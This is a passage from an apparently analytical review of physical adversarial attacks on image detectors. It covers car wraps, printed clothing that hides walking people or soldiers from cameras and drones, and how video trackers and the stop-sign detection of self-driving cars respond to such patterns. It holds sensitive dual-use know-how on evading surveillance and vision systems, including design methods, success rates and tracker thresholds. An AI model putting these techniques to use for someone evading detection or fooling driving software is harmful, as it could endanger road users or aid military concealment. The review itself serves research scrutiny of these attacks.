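| YOLOv5 | 28.8% to 59.5% | 31.6% to 19.8% | 3.9% to 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% to 63.2% | 39.7% to 47.3% | 4.7% to 10.5% |
| YOLO11 | Not reported | Not reported | 4.4% to 7.4% |
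| RT-DETR | 13.1% to 63.3% | 32.8% to 62.8% | 0% to 2.5% |
| SSD | Not reported | Not reported | 14.1% to 12.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Not reported | Not reported | 13.6% to 10.4% |

The team had computed the wrap's pattern for YOLOv3. The wrap clearly affected YOLOv5, the oldest of the YOLO models tested and the closest to YOLOv3, but had less effect on each newer version. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the plain one.

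Most of these changes are too small to be sure of. If about half the 394 pictures show the wrapped car, chance could easily produce a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points. YOLOv5's increase of 13 points is well outside that range, and YOLOv8's is on the edge of it. RT-DETR's 2.5% would be about five pictures. The team also took the two sets of photographs about a week apart, while the film was made and fitted, so the light and camera positions differed.

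Di and colleagues conclude that the attack was much weaker on real cars than in simulation. That is probably right, but the cars were also easier to detect in the real photographs. Without any pattern, YOLOv5 missed 29% of the simulated cars and only 4% of the real ones, so the simulation had more borderline cases in which a pattern could cause a miss. The intermediate test on a scale model gave an odd result, since YOLOv5 missed the model less often with the pattern than without it.

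They attribute part of the loss to adapting a pattern made for another car. But Liu and colleagues moved a pattern from an SUV to a sports car and a minibus and report that it stayed effective.

The team thinks that when the attack failed, the detector recognized the car by its outline and unpatterned parts. In one such picture, the confidence score fell from 0.90 to 0.74, still far above the threshold. When the attack succeeded, the detector either reported nothing or gave the car an absurd label such as "vase" or "suitcase". An analyst who saw such a label would still know that something was there.

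Like the two detectors described earlier, SSD missed the wrapped car less often in fading light. It missed the car in 12.7% of the daytime pictures and none of the evening ones.

The results by angle are harder to use, because Di and colleagues give no miss rates for separate directions or distances. They took 26 pictures of the wrapped car from a drone and report that detectors gave it labels such as "snowboard", "cell phone" and "bottle". They argue from this that the wrap is especially effective from above, where the camera mostly records the patterned roof. But they report no success rate for these pictures and no drone pictures of the plain car. Hartnett and colleagues found that a detector trained only on everyday photographs, as Di and colleagues' detectors were, could score zero on overhead pictures without any adversarial pattern. The viewpoint may therefore explain some of the strange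 labels.

### Why the results differ

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Di and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | One Jeep | Three cars | One Peugeot 307 |
| Pattern | Patches up to 1.2 m square | Roof patch of 1 square metre, or ground strips | Wrap over most of the body |
| Camera | Drone, mostly at 122 m | Balcony at 40 m, drone at 60 m | Ground level and rooftop, plus a few drone pictures |
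| Pattern made for the test site | No | Yes | No |
| Vehicle's movement | Driving | Parked and driving | Parked |
| Result | No working frame, or brief disruption below about 30 m | Confidence down by 25% to 80% | Change in miss rate from −3 to +13 points |
| Printed control pattern | None | None | None |

The desert and Australian trials are the easiest to compare, since both put a print of roughly a square metre on a vehicle's roof and filmed it from above. According to Zhang and colleagues, RAND's patches stopped working above about 30 m. The Australian patches were smaller but still worked at 40 m, and in at least one case at 60 m.

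This is evidence against a simple link between a print's size and the height at which it fails. The Australian team designed its patch to lower the detector's confidence in the car underneath, and prepared it for the size it would appear on camera. RAND's patches had a different purpose and the wrong scale, so some of RAND's difficulty came from the choice of attack. But the Australian results don't extend to 122 m, let alone the 250 km that Zhang and colleagues consider plausible in a war. An enemy is also unlikely to let the attacker practise with its camera position.

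None of the teams compared its printed pattern with an ordinary printed one. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a newer paper, partly addresses this by comparing its pattern with a rival adversarial one. It describes photographing a full-size Audi with each pattern and in its normal paint. The attack targets driving software that combines images from several cameras into an overhead map. The success rate counts only vehicles that the software detected in normal paint, so vehicles it would have missed anyway don't inflate the result.

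### The same car parked and driving

The desert trial can't separate the effect of movement from other causes of failure, because Hartnett and colleagues report no results for a parked Jeep filmed by the drone. Di and colleagues never drove their wrapped car, so the only remaining trial that might show this effect is the one with two cars on the Australian side street.

The change is clearer for the grey car. If it normally scores 0.90, its ratios give scores of about 0.23 when parked and 0.31 when moving, both well below a threshold of 0.5.

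Motion blur, a changing angle or distance from the balcony, or chance could explain the grey car's result. Light alone can't. The moving cars passed through both sun and shade, so if light were the only difference, the grey car's ratio would have fallen between the two parked values, 0.25 and 0.26.

The ratio could also rise if driving made the unpatched car harder to detect, even if the patch was just as effective. For example, a patched score of 0.23 gives a ratio of 0.26 if the unpatched car scores 0.90, but 0.34 if it scores 0.67. Du and colleagues don't report separate unpatched scores for parked and moving cars.

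A camera's view of a vehicle can change because the camera moves, as when a drone tracks a parked car, or because the vehicle moves, as when a truck drives past a fixed speed camera. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes both cases and proposes switching to a different patch as the view changes. In the experiment, the researchers switched the patches by hand because they had not built a sensor to locate the camera.

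On the Australian street, the cars moved but the camera stayed on a balcony, so every view was from above. The photographer walked all the way round the parked Peugeot, which gave a wider range of views. The moving cars were still better hidden than the parked one. The patterns and detectors were too different to prove that movement doesn't weaken a pattern's effect, but in these trials a close match between the pattern and the expected view seems to have mattered more than whether the car was moving.

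## How well do patterns on clothing hide a walking person?

Printed clothes can hide a walking person from some detectors in most frames of a short video filmed from a few metres away. In the most detailed test so far, a printed shirt, trousers and hat hid the wearer in 86% of frames, but they hid the wearer from start to finish in only 19 of 48 three-second clips. Most designs work less well from the side or from farther away.

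### What a body does to a pattern

A shirt changes shape with every step, unlike a car door, which keeps its shape while the car moves. Folds hide strips of the print and bring together parts that were far apart on the flat cloth. Arms swing across the chest, and sitting down hides much of the front. Garments also consist of several pieces sewn together, so the pattern breaks off at each seam and resumes at an unrelated point on the other side.

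When a person turns, part of the print is hidden and the rest looks narrower. Suppose the torso is a cylinder with a radius of 16 cm and a 40 cm wide print on its front. The table shows what a distant camera records as the person turns.

| Turn away from the camera | Share of the print out of sight | Width in the image, compared with the front view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0% | 100% |
| 30 degrees | 8% | 88% |
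| 60 degrees | 29% | 63% |
| 90 degrees | 50% | 36% |

The pattern looks most squeezed near the edges of the body, so its spacing varies across the image even if the cloth is smooth.

### From a cardboard patch to a T-shirt

People also look less alike than stop signs do, and early attacks on detectors relied on the sign's fixed appearance. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, looked for one patch that would work on people of any size, posture and dress. Their patch was about 40 cm square and meant to be held in front of the body. When they added it digitally to photographs of pedestrians, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%, so covering part of the body explains little of the drop.

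They then filmed a printed version and report that it worked quite well, but give no success rate. The person had to hold the patch in the right place, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. They suggested that simulating clothing might make it possible to put such a pattern on a T-shirt.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, built one using measurements of real cloth. They filmed people moving in a T-shirt with a checkerboard print and recorded how its corners shifted between frames. A formula called a thin plate spline then estimated how far every other point had moved:

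Δ(*p*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y* + Σ *c_i* *U*(‖*p_i* − *p*‖), where *U*(*r*) = *r*² log *r*

Here *p* is a point at position (*x*, *y*), Δ is its shift in one direction, and the *p_i* are the checkerboard corners. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole print. The sum bends it, with the *c_i* set so that the corners land where the camera recorded them. The team optimized the pattern's average effect over many of these measured distortions, as in EOT.

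The outdoor and indoor tests used 24 videos (928 frames) of two or three people walking, one of them in the printed T-shirt. The detectors reported a person only when their confidence was above 70%. At that threshold, they still found more than 97% of people in normal clothes. The table gives the share of frames in which each pattern hid the wearer.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
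|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch designed for cardboard | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern, no cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New pattern with cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The cloth model added about 20 percentage points in the filmed tests. A less smooth pattern with finer detail hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of filmed ones, probably because the camera could not capture its sharp edges.

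The T-shirt worked well when its wearer was within 4 m of the camera and turned no more than 20 degrees away from it. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, which Xu and colleagues attribute to part of the pattern being out of view. In the cylinder example only 8% is hidden at that angle, so distortion of the visible part may also have contributed. Beyond 7 m, the camera no longer recorded the pattern clearly.

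The team also filmed people in different postures, from the front and 1 to 2 m away. The T-shirt hid them from YOLOv2 in 63% of frames when they ran in place, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. It worked best in the most active posture, so the amount of shirt in view seems to have mattered more than the amount of movement.

### Does modelling the cloth help?

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, reached the opposite conclusion about cloth. They printed eight shirts and photographed a person wearing them in ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. They took 360 photographs, including controls, and no video. The best shirts hid the wearer from the detector YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against other detectors. A shirt designed with simulated crumpling did worse than the version designed without it, and the researchers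 suggest that the extra distortion made a good pattern harder to find.

Both teams used thin plate splines, but Xu and colleagues fitted theirs to the movement of a real shirt, while Wu and colleagues distorted the pattern at random. With random distortions, the pattern may be designed to withstand folds that shirts rarely make. One team tested its pattern by filming people walking, and the other took still photographs.

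Wu and colleagues also tested why patterns become less effective when printed. They printed photographs of people, laid small paper patches on them and photographed the result. These flat "paper dolls" fooled the detector only slightly more often than full-size posters did, and both did worse than digital patches. The team therefore attributes most of the loss to the camera's pixelation, compression and other processing. Cloth weakens the pattern further, but even a flat print loses much of its effect.

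*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also attacked YOLOv2 with printed clothes, compares still and moving people more directly. It reports success of up to 100% when the wearer was still and 77% when the wearer was moving. This supports the idea that movement makes hiding harder, though 77% is still a high success rate. But walking also changes the viewing angle, the distance and the folds in the clothes, so the 23-point gap has several possible causes.

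### Patterns that cover the whole garment

A single patch on the chest has little effect when the person turns away. Repeating it all over the cloth only partly solves the problem, because from most angles the camera records pieces of several copies instead of one whole patch. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem and measured it digitally. The whole patch designed by Thys's team lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 1.00 to 0.35, but a piece cut at random from a sheet of repeated copies lowered it only to 0.83.

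They designed a repeating texture so that any piece of it would work. Its opposite edges join seamlessly, and the software repeatedly tests pieces cut from random positions as it computes the texture. Random pieces of this texture lowered precision to 0.36, almost as much as the whole patch had, while random colours lowered it only to 0.96.

The team had a tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people wore them and turned slowly on the spot, 2 m from the camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The team calculated the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer at nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and averaged the results. The average was 89% for the dress, 77% for the T-shirt and 29% for the skirt, compared with 9% for a garment in random colours.

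The texture hid people from YOLOv2 almost every time when they were seen from the front or back. It worked less well from the side, where the camera sees less cloth, and at greater distances. Textures made for three other detectors scored between 70% and 93%, though the team had to halve the size of the pictures before passing them to YOLOv3. The paper describes transfer between detectors as "not very good".

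These clothes are also easy for people to spot. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) write that earlier designs either worked from only a few angles or were very conspicuous. They designed T-shirts and trousers that look like ordinary camouflage clothing, using a 3D model of the garments to allow for different views and folds. They report high success rates against several detectors, but two later teams found that the design did much worse in their simulations.

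### Hiding a person for a whole clip

One of those teams, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), tried to keep a person hidden throughout a walk. In earlier work, the software treated each frame as a separate picture, so a pattern could work well on average and still fail at the same point in every stride. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, the team instead computed its pattern on complete walking sequences.

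They simulated a man of standard size walking in a shirt, trousers and hat. A neural network trained to imitate cloth worked out how the shirt and trousers would move, for materials from light and soft to heavy and stiff, while the hat stayed rigid. The software drew each sequence from many directions and measured the detector's confidence *L_t* in every frame *t*. It then adjusted the pattern to lower a weighted sum of these values, in which each frame had the weight

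*w_t* = exp(*γL_t*) / Σ_*k* exp(*γL_k*)

As in Lou and colleagues' method for cars, the hardest cases get the most weight. If the confidence in three frames is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the third frame gets 53% of the total weight with *γ* = 1, compared with a third under equal weighting. A larger *γ* raises its share further.

The paper's main measure, the "sequence-level success rate", is calculated from individual frames despite its name. It is the share of frames in each video in which the detector misses the person, averaged across videos. The non-detection rate counts only videos in which the detector never finds the person. The table gives both rates against YOLOv3, the detector used to compute the pattern, for the full method and for versions with parts left out. The last column converts the published percentages to whole clips out of the 48 filmed for each version.

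| Version of the outfit | Frames hidden, simulated | Frames hidden, filmed | Clips hidden throughout, simulated | Clips hidden throughout, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95% | 86% | 74% | 19 of 48 |
| No hat | 71% | 62% | 22% | 6 of 48 |
| Computed frame by frame | 86% | 71% | 43% | 2 of 48 |
| No cloth simulation | 58% | 57% | 14% | 1 of 48 |

The frame-by-frame version hid the wearer in 71% of filmed frames, which would look like a strong result in most earlier papers. But the detector still found the wearer at least once in nearly every clip, so a high per-frame rate doesn't mean the wearer goes undetected throughout a clip. The three weakened versions in the last column all did much worse than the complete outfit, and the differences among them are small enough to be due to chance.

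Even when the wearer had on the complete outfit, the detector found them at least once in 29 of the 48 clips. It found them in about 23% of the frames in those clips, or roughly 40 out of every 180. A longer walk would give the detector more chances to find the wearer.

Simulating realistic folds made a large difference on real fabric, which supports Xu and colleagues over Wu and colleagues. The hat mattered nearly as much, perhaps because detectors rely heavily on the head. Older designs did not include hats, so some of the new outfit's lead over them may come from covering more of the person. In simulation, the new outfit without its hat hid the wearer in 71% of frames, compared with 81% for the repeating texture from Hu and colleagues.

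### What the walking test leaves open

The filmed test included two indoor and two outdoor clips from each of 12 directions. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many people wore the clothes. The camera was 2.5 to 3 m up, and the person started 3 m away. The reported downward angle of about 65 degrees is hard to reconcile with these distances. A camera 3 m up would need to tilt down only about 34 degrees to point at the waist of someone standing 3 m away.

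Camera angle matters because detectors may have trouble recognising people from above, whatever they are wearing. In simulation, the weakest rival pattern hid people in 7% of frames with the camera angled down at 40 degrees and in 53% at 70 degrees. The paper compares adversarial patterns with one another but gives no miss rate for ordinary clothes, so some of the 86% may not be due to the print. The new outfit was still far better than its rivals at 40 degrees, where it hid the person in 87% of frames. The comparison did not include lower angles, which many street cameras use.

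The same outfit also worked well against other detectors without any changes. It hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84% of filmed frames, from YOLOX in 81%, from SSD in 70% and from Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, in 63%. The paper's whole-clip results are only for YOLOv3, so they don't show how often the wearer would stay hidden from these other detectors for a full three seconds.

### Clothes designed for drones

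In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers to hide soldiers from drones. Their software simulates people in many poses and matches the lighting on the clothes to the background. It also varies the person's size in the picture, which raised success against Faster R-CNN from 59% to 93%. But the largest simulated person was only 1.5 times the height of the smallest, which is how much a person's height in the picture changes when a drone moves from 100 m away to 150 m.

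The table shows the share of simulated test pictures in which each detector missed the person. One pattern was made to fool Faster R-CNN and the other to fool YOLOv8.

| Detector | Pattern made for Faster R-CNN | Pattern made for YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
| Mask R-CNN | 96% | 79% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 58% |
| FCOS | 96% | 68% |
| SSD | 78% | 57% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
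| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |

The first pattern transferred to other detectors much better than the second, and even matched the second against YOLOv8. Only the first pattern consistently beat earlier methods, although Yan and colleagues say this of their method as a whole. A rival pattern made for YOLOv8 did better than their second pattern on five of the eight detectors.

Their simulations also show how much a success rate depends on the rule for counting a detection. Researchers usually require the detector's box to overlap the true box around the person by a minimum amount, calculated as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The repeating texture from Hu and colleagues hid people from Faster R-CNN in 62% of pictures when the required overlap was 0.5, the value its designers had used, but in only 12% when it was 0.1. In half the pictures, the detector had reported a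 person in roughly the right place but drawn the box badly, so a guard would still have received an alert. With the required overlap at 0.1, the camouflage clothing from Hu and colleagues had success rates of only 4% against Faster R-CNN and 16% against YOLOv8.

For the outdoor test, the team used a drone to film one person wearing the pattern made for Faster R-CNN. The team measured the share of frames in which five detectors missed the person and concluded that the clothes stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed. The paper doesn't state the drone's height or distance. It also doesn't report how often the clothes hid the person for a whole video, so the outdoor result can't be compared with the 19 clips out of 48.

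The simulated drone looked down at only 2 to 18 degrees. At 18 degrees, a drone 100 m up is about 300 m away along the ground, and a closer drone at that height would look down more steeply. Zhou's team computed its pattern for angles of 40 to 70 degrees. A drone that approaches and flies over a person passes through both ranges and the gap between them, and neither team has shown that one outfit works at all of these angles.

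### Can moving people be hidden?

The 2019 T-shirt hid walking people in about half of filmed frames, and the newest outfits do considerably better. These results disprove the strongest form of the claim, that patterns cannot hide a moving person at all. They are also hard to reconcile with Hinton's choice of a person as his example of an unsuitable target, at least for cameras a few metres away.

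Distance is a more serious obstacle than walking. With the example camera used earlier, a torso 50 cm wide is about 280 pixels wide at 3 m, 28 at 30 m and only 7 at 122 m, the height from which RAND filmed most of its Jeep footage. The clothing tests that state distances got most of their results at 2 to 4 m. Tests of the visible and infrared clothing described earlier reached 20 m, and *AdvSerial* tested a person at up to 30 m, still far less than 122 m. A drone with a powerful zoom lens could preserve more of the pattern from farther away, but the extra detail would also help the detector.

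The people in these tests also behaved in ways that helped the patterns work. They walked a few steps or turned on the spot, in view of a camera whose position the designers had roughly planned for. Someone on a longer journey may sit down, carry a bag or put on a coat. Xu and colleagues found that their T-shirt could fail when a hand covered much of the print. Busy surroundings were less of a problem, and the T-shirt still worked in 54% of frames at a crowded road crossing.

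Most of the detectors tested in these clothing studies are old. YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN had been out for several years when the first T-shirts appeared, and the newest detector, YOLOv9, dates from 2024. A newer detector can still be easier to fool than an older one, since the drone clothing worked better against YOLOv9 than against YOLOv3, which came out in 2018. But a pattern can do poorly if its designer guesses wrong about the detector. The YOLOv8 pattern had a success rate of 14% against YOLOv9.

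Hiding from human observers is a separate problem from fooling image recognition. Zhou's team started from photographs of real garments to keep its outfit plausible. Yan and colleagues steered their pattern towards military colours, which raised the clothing's colour similarity to its surroundings from 64% to 75%, according to a software measure. That score doesn't show whether a sentry would notice the clothes.

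## Is a video harder to fool than a single picture?

A video is usually harder to fool because it gives a detector many chances to find the object. A pattern that works 99% of the time will probably hide a truck in one photograph, but a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 100 pictures of the truck in 3.3 seconds, and the pattern will fail in about one of them on average. However, many video systems raise an alarm only after several detections close together. The truck can then go an hour or more without raising an alarm if the pattern's failures are scattered at random, but less than a minute if they come in bursts.

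### Where the 3.3 seconds come from

Zhang and colleagues assume that the pattern hides a vehicle in 99% of frames, that the video runs at 30 frames a second, and that errors are uncorrelated, so a detection in one frame doesn't change the chance of a detection in the next. If *s* is the share of frames in which the pattern works, the detector has a 1 − *s* chance of finding the vehicle in each frame and takes an average of 1/(1 − *s*) frames to find it. With *s* = 0.99, that is 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

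The time until detection varies a lot around this average. The vehicle's chance of staying hidden for *n* frames in a row is *s*ⁿ, so half the time it is detected within about 2.3 seconds. It has a 5% chance of staying hidden for 10 seconds and about a one in 70 million chance of staying hidden for a minute.

The result also depends heavily on the attack's assumed success rate. At 99.9%, the average wait for a detection is 33 seconds, and at 90% it is a third of a second. YOLOv5 missed Di and colleagues' wrapped Peugeot in 17% of daytime pictures. At that rate, it would detect the car about 25 times in every second of video.

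RAND's researchers consider one detection every 3.3 seconds "sufficient for a clever processing algorithm to create an accurate track". A vehicle at 15 m/s covers about 50 m in that time. On an empty desert road, software could easily match two detections 50 m apart to the same vehicle, but in city traffic there might be a dozen vehicles to choose from.

### Failures that come in bursts

Errors in real video are probably correlated, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Between two frames, a vehicle at 15 m/s moves half a metre, and a drone that circles it once a minute changes its viewing direction by 0.2 degrees. If the detector finds the vehicle in one frame, it will probably find it in the next.

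Correlation between errors doesn't change the average number of detections. A pattern that works in 99% of frames allows an average of 18 detections a minute. If errors are independent, the detections are scattered through the minute. If they are strongly correlated, all 18 might come in a single 0.6-second burst, perhaps when sunlight reflects off the roof, and the vehicle would stay hidden for the rest of the minute.

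In walking tests by Zhou and colleagues, an outfit that worked in 86% of frames hid the wearer throughout 19 of 48 clips. If the detector's errors were independent from frame to frame, the chance of hiding someone throughout a 180-frame clip would be less than one in 500 billion. Some of this clustering of errors probably reflects the direction of the walk.

Zhao and colleagues measured clustering more directly. They filmed altered stop signs outdoors from 25 m away to about 1 m, and recorded the success rate over each whole video and over its best 100 frames at distances above 10 m. Excluding a pattern restricted to red, the success rate over a whole video was as low as 53%, but every pattern reached at least 93% in its best 100 frames. If each frame were an independent trial with a 53% chance of success, the success rate in a stretch of 100 frames would typically be within 5 percentage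 points of 53%. As in the team's other tests, the successes were concentrated at longer distances.

One fixed change can also affect many different frames. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) describes a single perturbation computed for all the frames of a surveillance video, with most of the changes in the background. According to the researchers, computing a separate perturbation for each frame tends to cause visible flicker. Like van Lier and colleagues' attack, theirs edits the video file, so the perturbation keeps its size and place in the frame, unlike a pattern on a moving truck.

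### How software follows an object

A tracker links detections into paths. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the tracker design most driving systems use.

The tracker predicts where each object it already follows should be in the next frame. It pairs these predictions with the detector's new boxes that overlap them most. It then updates each paired object's estimated position and speed with a Kalman filter, a formula that averages the prediction and the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. Suppose a truck is at pixel 500 and moving right at 10 pixels per frame. The tracker predicts pixel 510, but the detector reports the truck at 514. If the filter gives both equal weight, it puts the truck at 512 and raises the estimated speed slightly.

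A box that matches no known object may show a new object or be a mistake by the detector. The tracker confirms a track only after the detector has reported the box in several frames. Jia and colleagues cite a recommended wait of 0.2 seconds, or six frames in a row at 30 frames a second.

If the detector misses a tracked object, the tracker keeps moving the object's predicted position at its last known speed, which is called coasting. After 20 missed frames, the truck's predicted position has moved 200 pixels. If the truck has kept its speed and direction, the next detection overlaps the prediction and the track continues. If it has braked or turned, the two may not overlap, and the tracker has to start a new track. The tracker drops a track after a set time without a match, and the recommended limit is 2 seconds, or 60 frames. Jia and colleagues add that real systems often use shorter limits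 for both confirming and dropping a track.

With these settings, a tracker could not reliably follow the vehicle in RAND's estimate. The chance of 60 misses in a row after a detection is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so the tracker would drop the vehicle in more than half the gaps between detections, even if it had confirmed a track in the first place. RAND's "clever" algorithm would need a longer memory and probably some knowledge of where vehicles can drive.

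### How many detections make a track

Suppose a tracker confirms a track after three detections within five frames. A frame completes this pattern if the detector finds the vehicle in that frame and in at least two of the previous four. There are six ways to choose two frames out of four, so when the chance *p* of a detection in each frame is small, the chance that a given frame completes the pattern is about 6*p*³.

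If the disguise works in 99% of frames, *p* is 0.01 and 6*p*³ is 0.000006, so the tracker confirms a track about once every 167,000 frames, or every hour and a half. If it works in 90% of frames, there are ten times as many detections, but confirmation is nearly a thousand times as frequent, with a frame completing the pattern about every 6 seconds.

These figures assume independent errors. The table compares independent errors with errors that come in bursts averaging 10 frames, where each detection has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. It gives the average wait for the first confirmation, starting with the target hidden. These waits are slightly longer than the figures above because completed patterns tend to come close together.

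| Rule for confirming a track | 90% of frames hidden, independent errors | 90% hidden, errors in bursts | 99% hidden, independent errors | 99% hidden, errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Three detections in five frames | 8 seconds | 4 seconds | 96 minutes | 41 seconds |
| Six detections in a row | 10 hours | 5 seconds | About 1,000 years | 56 seconds |

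Bursts of detections help the attacker if one detection is enough to give the vehicle away, because they leave longer gaps between detections. If the tracker needs several detections, bursts help the observer, because a single burst can supply them all. With independent errors, the number of detections the tracker requires changes the wait from seconds to centuries, but with bursts it makes less than a twofold difference. A per-frame success rate therefore can't show how long a vehicle would stay hidden unless researchers also report how the failures were grouped and how many detections the tracker required.

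An observer can't simply choose the most sensitive rule, because detectors also report objects that aren't there. If a rock looks like a truck in 1% of frames and the errors are independent, a tracker that requires one detection reports a false truck every 3.3 seconds, while one that requires three detections in five frames reports one about every hour and a half. False alarms can also come in bursts, for example while a shadow falls across the rock.

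### Losing a track that already exists

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack must succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect a tracker, and that no existing attack on detectors had come close. They base the 98% figure on the 60-frame limit for dropping a track, since hiding an object in 59 of 60 frames is a 98.3% success rate and still isn't enough.

That argument applies to an object the tracker already follows. A vehicle that already carries its pattern when it comes into view only has to stop a track from starting, which can be much easier. If the tracker needs six detections in a row and errors are independent between frames, a pattern that works in 72% of frames delays confirmation by a minute and a half on average. The requirement for dropping a track matters when the detector recognises the vehicle before the pattern takes effect, for example if the vehicle first appears from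 an unprotected side.

Even then, the 98% boundary isn't sharp and depends on how long the attacker can wait, as the table shows for independent errors and a 60-frame limit.

| Frames in which the pattern works | Average time until the tracker drops the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 72% | More than a year |
| 90% | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 14 seconds |
| 99% | 3 seconds |

If detections cluster in bursts averaging 10 frames, a pattern that hides the vehicle in 90% of frames leaves gaps averaging 90 frames, and the tracker would lose the vehicle within three or four seconds instead of three minutes.

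Later in 2019, Zhao and colleagues reported that most of their stop-sign patterns worked in at least 99 frames of their best 100-frame stretch indoors. The sign was therefore hidden for at least 50 frames in a row, close to the 60 needed to make a tracker lose an object. This suggests that attacks on detectors can sometimes last long enough to defeat a tracker, at least indoors and with a sign that doesn't move.

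### Tests on driving systems

Self-driving cars are useful for studying this problem because researchers can check whether a missed detection has any consequences. The target is usually a fixed stop sign and the camera moves, so the view changes much as it would if a patterned vehicle drove past a fixed camera.

Zhao and colleagues mounted a phone in a car and drove past an altered stop sign from 25 m away, at two speeds. On a straight road, the pattern hid the sign in 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the rates were 64% and 60%. This is unusually direct evidence about speed, since the camera covered nearly the same range of views at both speeds. Driving five times as fast lowered the rate by only three or four percentage points, while turning left lowered it by 11 or 12.

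Even with the pattern, the car had many chances to detect the sign. At 30 km/h, a car covers 25 m in 3 seconds, or about 90 frames, and the detector would find the sign in about 25 of them. If the errors were independent from frame to frame, a tracker that needs three detections in five frames would confirm the sign after an average of 0.7 seconds, or about 6 m of travel.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such patterns would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs using five earlier attacks and filmed them from a driving lane, from 45 m to 4 m away. They measured how often each detector found each sign in each of nine distance ranges and fed those rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, route-planning software from Baidu's Apollo system and speed control from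 OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

The car stopped for the sign in all 30 runs for each attack, at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). The team explains that the tracker always confirmed the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time. At 30 mph, that point was about 15 m from the sign. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90% of frames, even with Zhao's pattern on it.

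The paper contrasts this result with per-frame success rates of up to 71%, but that figure exaggerates how well the attack worked. It comes from an attack, originally designed by Eykholt's team, on YOLOv2.

| Distance from the sign | YOLOv2 finds the normal sign | YOLOv2 finds the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% |
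| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The 71% is the share of frames in which the detector missed the altered sign, averaged equally across nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 m, the detector never found the normal sign either. Its average miss rate for the normal sign, calculated the same way, was 66%, so the pattern accounts for only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one.

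The attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. Zhao and colleagues had hidden their sign from the detector in 70% of frames at 10 to 15 m, but in Wang and colleagues' test the detector found it in every frame at that distance. Wang and colleagues used Zhao's images but printed them again and filmed from the lane, and their copy of the detector may have differed. They also had to reconstruct the source code for some of the other attacks because the original designers couldn't supply it.

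The simulator was also limited by its assumption that errors within each distance range were independent. It dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for that range. If real misses came in long runs, they might have kept the sign hidden past the braking point. However, a tracker needs only a few detections, and a 90% detection rate leaves little room for long runs of misses.

The team then redesigned the attacks to account for how large the sign appears on a real approach and where the car has to brake. They report that the violation rate rose by around 70%, presumably percentage points, since it had been zero. An attacker can therefore gain more from a few well-timed successes than from a high average success rate over the whole approach.

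Tests on commercial systems gave mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early counterexample, reports that speed-limit signs altered without access to the model's internals consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. But tracking is less of an obstacle to making software misread a sign than to hiding the sign, since the software can keep following an object it has misread.

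A broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), found that some published attacks worked 100% of the time against particular functions of commercial systems. Most didn't carry over to other systems, and overall success was much lower than expected. The paper suggests that one major reason is "spatial memorization", a common design in which the system stores signs it has already detected. A car with this design may need to recognise a stop sign only once on its approach. If the pattern hides the sign in 95% of frames and errors are independent, the chance of hiding it in all of 90 frames is about 1%. The same memory should make fake signs more effective, because a single false detection could also persist.

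A tracker can fail without any attack if it discards useful history. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label. It relabelled the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep past positions when the label changes, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

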